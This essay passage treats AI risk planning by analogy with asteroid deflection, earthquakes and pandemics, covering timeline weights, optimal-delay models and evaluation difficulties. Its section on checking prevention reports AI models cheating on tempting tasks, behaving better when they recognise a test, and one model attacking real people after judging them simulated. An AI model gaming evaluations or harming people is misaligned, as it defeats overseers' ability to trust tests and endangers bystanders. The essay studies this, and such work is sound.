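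Greenblatt roughly endorsed placing 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The essay adjusts these figures using the guess that, compared with work on decisions in 2029–2036, work on earlier decisions does three times as much good and work on later ones does a third as much. The period before 2029 then has 44% of the total weight, and the period after 2036 has 13%.

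The essay uses these weights to decide whether someone should start a two-year master's degree in January 2027. The degree would make the student 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 but stop them from contributing before then. Without the leverage adjustment, they would lose the 15% of importance before 2029 and gain 40% of the 45% that follows, or 18%, so the degree would be worthwhile. With the adjustment, they would lose 44% and gain 17%.

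The multiplier of three is a rough estimate based on answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey, and the essay says the figure may be totally wrong. But a much lower multiplier would lead to the same decision, because the degree isn't worthwhile if work before 2029 does more than 1.2 times as much good as work in 2029–2036.

In the three-date example, AGI is half as likely to arrive in 2 years as in 10, so the two-year case deserves priority only if a unit of work there does more than twice as much good. Crowding alone would make immediately useful work five times as valuable in the two-year case. A multiplier of three would also be enough, but only if survival is worth about the same at both dates. The table shows how the comparison changes if survival is worth more at one date than another. It uses the essay's multipliers and treats the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios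 as rough stand-ins for 2, 10 and 30 years.

| Assumption | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal leverage at every date | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Leverage of 3, 1 and ⅓ | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| The same, with Taylor's values for the future | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| The same, with MacAskill's values for the future | 44% | 46% | 10% |

Each figure is that date's share of the value of extra work. The top two dates swap order between Taylor's estimates and MacAskill's, although both think 2035 is better than 2027 and disagree only about how much better. All the inputs are opinions, and the staff in the 2024 survey may already have allowed for the value of the future, in which case the last two rows count it twice. The probabilities are also open to dispute. Someone who agreed with Lifland and colleagues that AI will probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027 would put most of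 the probability on the earliest case, and would prefer to plan for it even if work had no extra leverage there.

### Spreading the work across dates

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that planners should prepare for the whole range of plausible dates. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from that range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected projects that take five years or more.

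Ord gives the example of a book, which needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to matter. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It would still be the better choice if it promised at least 25% more good than the best quick project. This comparison leaves out the extra value of working now, while the field is small. Ord guesses that after people allow for both this and AI dates, a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off remains their best about half the time.

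Ord gives some examples from his own career. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When he started writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, he wasn't sure he should, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now says there was time for the book to have a real impact. Ord chose these successes in hindsight, so they show that slow projects can succeed but not how often they do.

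One commenter on the essay thought Ord's distribution was much too wide, and noted that a 20-year project would probably come too late under the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Those forecasts have since moved earlier. If AGI had a 60% chance of arriving within five years, Ord's book would keep only 40% of its value, so its potential benefit would have to be two and a half times that of a quick project for the two to be equally worthwhile.

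Slow research may keep some of its value even if AGI arrives before it is finished. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AI systems could continue the unfinished work, and would rely less on their own judgement if humans had already worked out what to pursue. The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, since researchers could spend the same time on current AI systems or policy. He also worried that a flawed theory could mislead the AI systems that built on it.

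In the three-date example, work that takes five years has no value if AGI arrives in two years. If the work instead kept a tenth of its leverage in the two-year case, that case would account for 16% of the work's total value, still less than the case's 20% share of the risk.

People can agree about the dates and still make different plans, because they have different opportunities. Delaney suggests planning overall for an early date, at about the 30th percentile of the arrival distribution, but wants people to specialise according to their position. MacAskill and Taylor give similar examples.

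| Person or project | Dates to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts | Very early | They can influence decisions now |
| Experienced alignment researchers | Early | They can start work without training |
| Large funders | Around 2035 | Organisations need time to spend large sums well |
| Candidates for junior political office | 2035 or later | They may rise to more powerful posts |
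| School pupils | Late | They have time to gain skills and seniority |
| Groups building an AI safety community in China | Late | The work is slow, and China is more likely to lead by then |

The right plan for one more person also depends on what everybody else is doing, and nobody seems to have counted how many people are working on each range of dates. Delaney suggests analysing how the field's effort is divided among them. Ord says he doesn't know the full portfolio, and *Timelines to what?* leaves open whether the field's current allocation is far from the one its weights imply. One of Delaney's readers proposed a grid with projects as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough leverage rating in each cell. Projects that scored well in every column would suit people who are very unsure of the date, and comparing the grid with current staffing would show which dates the field had neglected.

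## Where the comparison between asteroids and AI fails

Astronomers' ratings don't change an asteroid's orbit, but AI companies can change their plans in response to a rating. They also decide when to build and release their systems, and they earn money by doing so. These differences would matter even if forecasters agreed on every probability and had a good background frequency for AI catastrophes.

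### People help to set the date

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The date also depends on them, since companies choose how fast to develop AI and governments could slow them down.

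The Palermo formula can make delay look useful when it isn't. Postponing a 5% chance of catastrophe from 10 years away to 20 lowers the score by 0.3, even if AI is just as dangerous when it arrives. Delay reduces the total risk only if q(t) falls in the meantime, and it also makes people wait longer for whatever benefits AI would bring.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the risk of a fatal heart attack builds up month by month. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not forever. The heart disease stands for the ordinary deaths of 170,000 people a day.

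Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

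He then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let h₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and h₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or 0.07%). Life expectancy is highest if people launch when

yearly fall in q(t) = h₀ × (1 − q(t)) − h₁

The right side is roughly the share of people who would die during another year of waiting and miss a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as research cuts the risk by more than this share during that year. The table gives solutions to this equation for a risk that falls by a fixed proportion each year.

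| Risk if launched now | Best delay if risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom reports the same pattern, in which people usually have little reason to wait if safety progress is very slow, and soon have no need to wait longer if it is very fast. In the model, it can also be best to launch while the risk is still high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it is down to about 19%.

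That tolerance comes from counting only people who are alive now. Suppose the aim is instead to give humanity the best chance of a long future, and the risk of extinction from other causes is 1 in 1,000 a year. The loss from another year of waiting is then at most 0.1% instead of about 2%. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay goes from 8 months to 29 years, by which time that risk is under 1%. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best on this view. In a forum discussion of his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told one critic that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but thought it worth working out as part of a more complicated ethics. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

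In a later version of the model, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Researchers can't study AGI itself until it is built, so he expects their fastest progress in the first weeks and months afterward. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. This is almost the opposite of the lesson from asteroids, which need a smaller push the earlier they are deflected. However, the burst of progress is only an assumption, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

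### What one company's delay achieves

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. No incident had prompted the decision.

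Delaying a training run by six weeks delays AGI by less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of 2–3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks, so the company lost little progress.

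Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both lengths in the AI Futures Project's model, so the estimates in the table are not independent.

| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
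|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in the first two columns) | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

A waiting period can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies to each new model in turn. The effect is still limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

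These estimates measure changes in p(t), but Anthropic delayed its training run mainly to change q(t). If dangerous capabilities were a year away, postponing them by two and a half days would lower R by 0.7%. Six weeks of work on security and alignment might lower the danger by more than that, or not at all. A planner would have to estimate that effect separately.

A small funder can hardly affect the date, so treating it as fixed may be good enough. But for a government or a leading AI company, changing the date is one of the main options, and treating it as fixed leaves that option out.

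### Some people gain from an earlier date

Bostrom's basic model has one decision-maker with one life expectancy, but he points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch. Suppose that launching today carries a 50% risk, and that the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year. By his equation, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%, while someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months and accept a risk of 48%.

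Companies and countries also compete. Amodei estimates that the top American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds 6–12 months. In the table of best delays, the wait for a 50% risk that halves each year is 3.9 years, several times longer than those leads. A company that waited that long alone would fall behind, and a competitor might build the more dangerous system anyway.

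Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from this. Amodei wants to slow development but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

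Nobody profits from an asteroid impact, so a higher score on the Torino or Palermo scale gives everyone a reason to prevent it. If a score for AI rose because AGI looked closer, a safety funder might spend more on alignment, but an investor or a defence ministry might spend more on building AGI first. Publishing the score could then bring AGI's arrival forward.

Disputes in asteroid defence, such as the one over nuclear devices in the 2019 exercise, are about how to stop the asteroid and who should pay, and none of the parties wants it to arrive sooner.

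### When prevention adds to the danger

Some alignment research makes AI more useful, and so more profitable to develop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Researchers worried about alignment helped develop the method, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a boom in AI investment.

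Anthropic's strategy involves a similar trade-off. Amodei wants the company to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competitors copy them. He writes that this works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

The three-date example shows how much acceleration would cancel a gain in safety. In the version where the chance of catastrophe is 10% if AGI arrives in two years, 5% in ten and 2% in thirty, the total risk is 4.8%. A research programme that cut each of those chances by a tenth would lower the total to 4.3%. If the programme also sped up AGI, moving 6.7 percentage points of probability from the thirty-year case to the two-year case, the total would return to 4.8%. R would then be 14% higher than at the start, because more of the risk would come early. If the chance of catastrophe were the same at every date, the acceleration would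 not cancel any of the gain, although it would leave less time for other work.

Safer methods can also lead people to take risks they would otherwise have refused. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company will launch AGI only if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. At 40%, it doesn't launch. If a new technique lowers the chance to 15%, it launches, and the risk from its AGI rises from zero to 15%. The technique still helps if the company, or a less careful competitor, would have launched anyway.

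Astronomers have worried about a version of this problem for decades, because a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one towards it. In the 1994 essay *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro accepted that the impact risk was real but considered the technology for diverting asteroids even more dangerous. They also made the case that year in *Nature*, in *Dangers of asteroid deflection*, and wrote a book chapter with Gregory Canavan and Alan Harris.

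Sagan also told the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily. According to Skeptic magazine, the residents drained a marsh to improve their health, and their enemies then crossed the dry ground and destroyed the city.

His argument depended on how rarely anyone would need deflection technology. According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, he put the chance of needing to deflect an asteroid in any 50-year period at about 1 in 10,000, and thought misuse was almost certainly more likely. If a permanent deflection system created a 1 in 5,000 chance of a deliberate impact over the same period, it would add twice as much risk as it removed, assuming the impacts were equally bad.

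Others think this fear is exaggerated. The careers charity 80,000 Hours once cited Sagan for the claim that deliberate asteroid deflection could be the greatest threat to Earth from space this century. In December 2024 it revised its page to reflect the arguments in Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*.

Deflecting an asteroid away from Earth is also physically easier than deflecting one towards it. A push of about 0.67 centimetres per second, applied ten years ahead, would turn a direct hit into a bare miss. If an asteroid were going to pass 50 Earth radii away, a little closer than the Moon, an attacker would need about 50 times that push to make it hit Earth, or roughly 125 times the push that DART gave Dimorphos. The attacker would also have to aim, whereas any miss is enough for the defender. A keyhole could make an attack far easier, but only if a suitable asteroid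 happened to pass near one.

Asteroid defence is also dual-use, but it does harm only if somebody misuses it on purpose, whereas alignment research can hasten AGI even when everyone involved means well. Governments can also wait to build a deflection system until astronomers find a threatening asteroid, though they lose some lead time by waiting, while alignment researchers have no equally clear point at which to start.

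Planners can correct for this by subtracting any danger the work adds when they calculate its leverage, which can then be negative. Two projects that lower the risk equally in a laboratory test may deserve different ratings if only one also makes AI more capable.

### Checking whether prevention worked

Astronomers measured DART's effect from Earth. They could track a threatening asteroid the same way for years after a mission, and send another spacecraft if the first had not deflected it enough.

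Alignment researchers test a model by putting it in situations where it could cheat or do harm. The results are hard to interpret if the model recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the auditors found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test, and linked those signs to a choice it made. The figure was 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much treating the situation as a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

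A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the model cheated in 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and made this comparison on a single task.

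OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was meant to measure changed their results substantially, and a false description had the opposite effect to a true one. Researchers therefore can't correct for the difference between tests and real use by marking every test result down by a standard amount.

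Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model more dangerous. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated.

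Bostrom's paper also gives an example of how much passing a test lowers the estimated risk. He supposes that nobody knows how dangerous a new AGI is, and that its chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Its chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. One pass then lowers the average to about 20%, mostly by making the highest risks unlikely. A second pass, with no further safety work, lowers it only to 12%. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

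If half of the systems that would have failed instead recognise the test and behave well, a pass lowers the average from 50% to only 40%. A planner who assumed that no system recognised the test would put the risk at half its proper level, or 0.3 units too low on a Palermo-style scale. A failure would be as informative as before, because recognising the test in this way never causes a system to fail.

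An asteroid deflection can also go wrong in unexpected ways. In the 2019 exercise, a deflection broke off a dangerous fragment. But telescopes could track the fragment, and an asteroid does not behave differently when it is observed, whereas an AI system might.

### Harm without a single impact

An asteroid impact happens on a single day. Bostrom models the launch of superintelligence as a single event too, but notes that it may actually be a long series of advances and deployments. He expects his main conclusions to hold in that case. He also considers the possibility that AI systems just short of AGI will make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or by raising the stakes between rival countries until they go to war.

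Spreading the danger over time changes an asteroid-style score even if the total probability stays the same. A 5% chance of catastrophe exactly ten years from now has nearly the same total probability as a 0.5% chance in each of the next ten years. But the relative risk, R, is about 2.9 times as high when the danger is spread out, because some of it comes sooner. A planner could therefore raise AI's score by almost half a unit just by describing the danger as spread over the ten years instead of concentrated at the end.

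The risk of an AI catastrophe can also be spread across many systems. If ten companies each deploy an AI system with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. If all ten systems were trained the same way and have the same hidden flaw, they might fail together or not at all, and the chance could be as low as 0.5%. Astronomers can add up the probabilities of an asteroid's possible impacts because they calculate them from the same set of simulated orbits. Nobody has an equivalent way to work out how the failures of different AI systems are related.

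Severity is also harder to define for AI. An asteroid impact releases its energy at once, but people might hand over decisions to AI gradually, with no single step that anyone would call a catastrophe. At best, a scoring rule could use a threshold, such as humans no longer being able to shut down the leading systems, and rate the chance of crossing it by a given year.

One advantage of gradual harm would be that early failures could serve as warnings. The attack by Mythos 5 gave researchers a real case to study, while an asteroid that hits only once gives astronomers no earlier impact to learn from. Such warnings help only if later failures resemble the early ones.

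### Earthquakes and pandemics

Earthquakes may seem a better model for AGI than asteroids, because nobody knows in advance when they will happen. In 1985, scientists at the US Geological Survey were 95% confident that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, California, before 1993, but it didn't happen until 2004.

Engineers can design for an earthquake without knowing when it will happen. American building codes have long relied on maps of shaking so strong that a given place has only a 2% chance of experiencing it in 50 years, or about once in 2,475 years. A building on that site must meet the same standard before anyone moves in, whether the earthquake comes next spring or in 40 years.

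Amodei's proposals for legislation resemble a building code in this respect, since they don't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over which models to block, given the current state of risk assessment science. He would rather limit the computing power that companies can spend on AI research and development.

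The comparison with earthquakes has limits too. Seismologists have long records, and the average rate of earthquakes hardly changes from one decade to the next, but the chance of AGI in a given year can change greatly within months. Engineers can also test part of a building on a shaking table and trust the result, while AI evaluators often can't trust their tests.

Pandemics resemble an AI catastrophe more closely than asteroid impacts do in several ways. Nobody knows when the next pandemic will start or which pathogen will cause it, and people can start one by accident. Research on dangerous viruses can help prevent a pandemic or cause one. The harm from a pandemic also builds up over months and in many places.

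Health planners don't know when the next pandemic will start, so they fund work that would help against many pathogens. Since 2018 the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases has included "Disease X", a placeholder for one not yet identified. Regulators authorised the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, largely because researchers had already studied messenger RNA and related coronaviruses for many years. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days.

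A planner who applied the pandemic approach to AI would favour alignment methods that might work on several kinds of AI, and would keep a trained workforce and spare computing power ready for a sudden advance. But most of a pandemic plan takes effect after the first people fall ill, and a vaccine that arrives eleven months later still saves millions of lives. If a misaligned AI had already taken control, safety researchers might have less time than that to respond, or none, so they would need working alignment methods beforehand.
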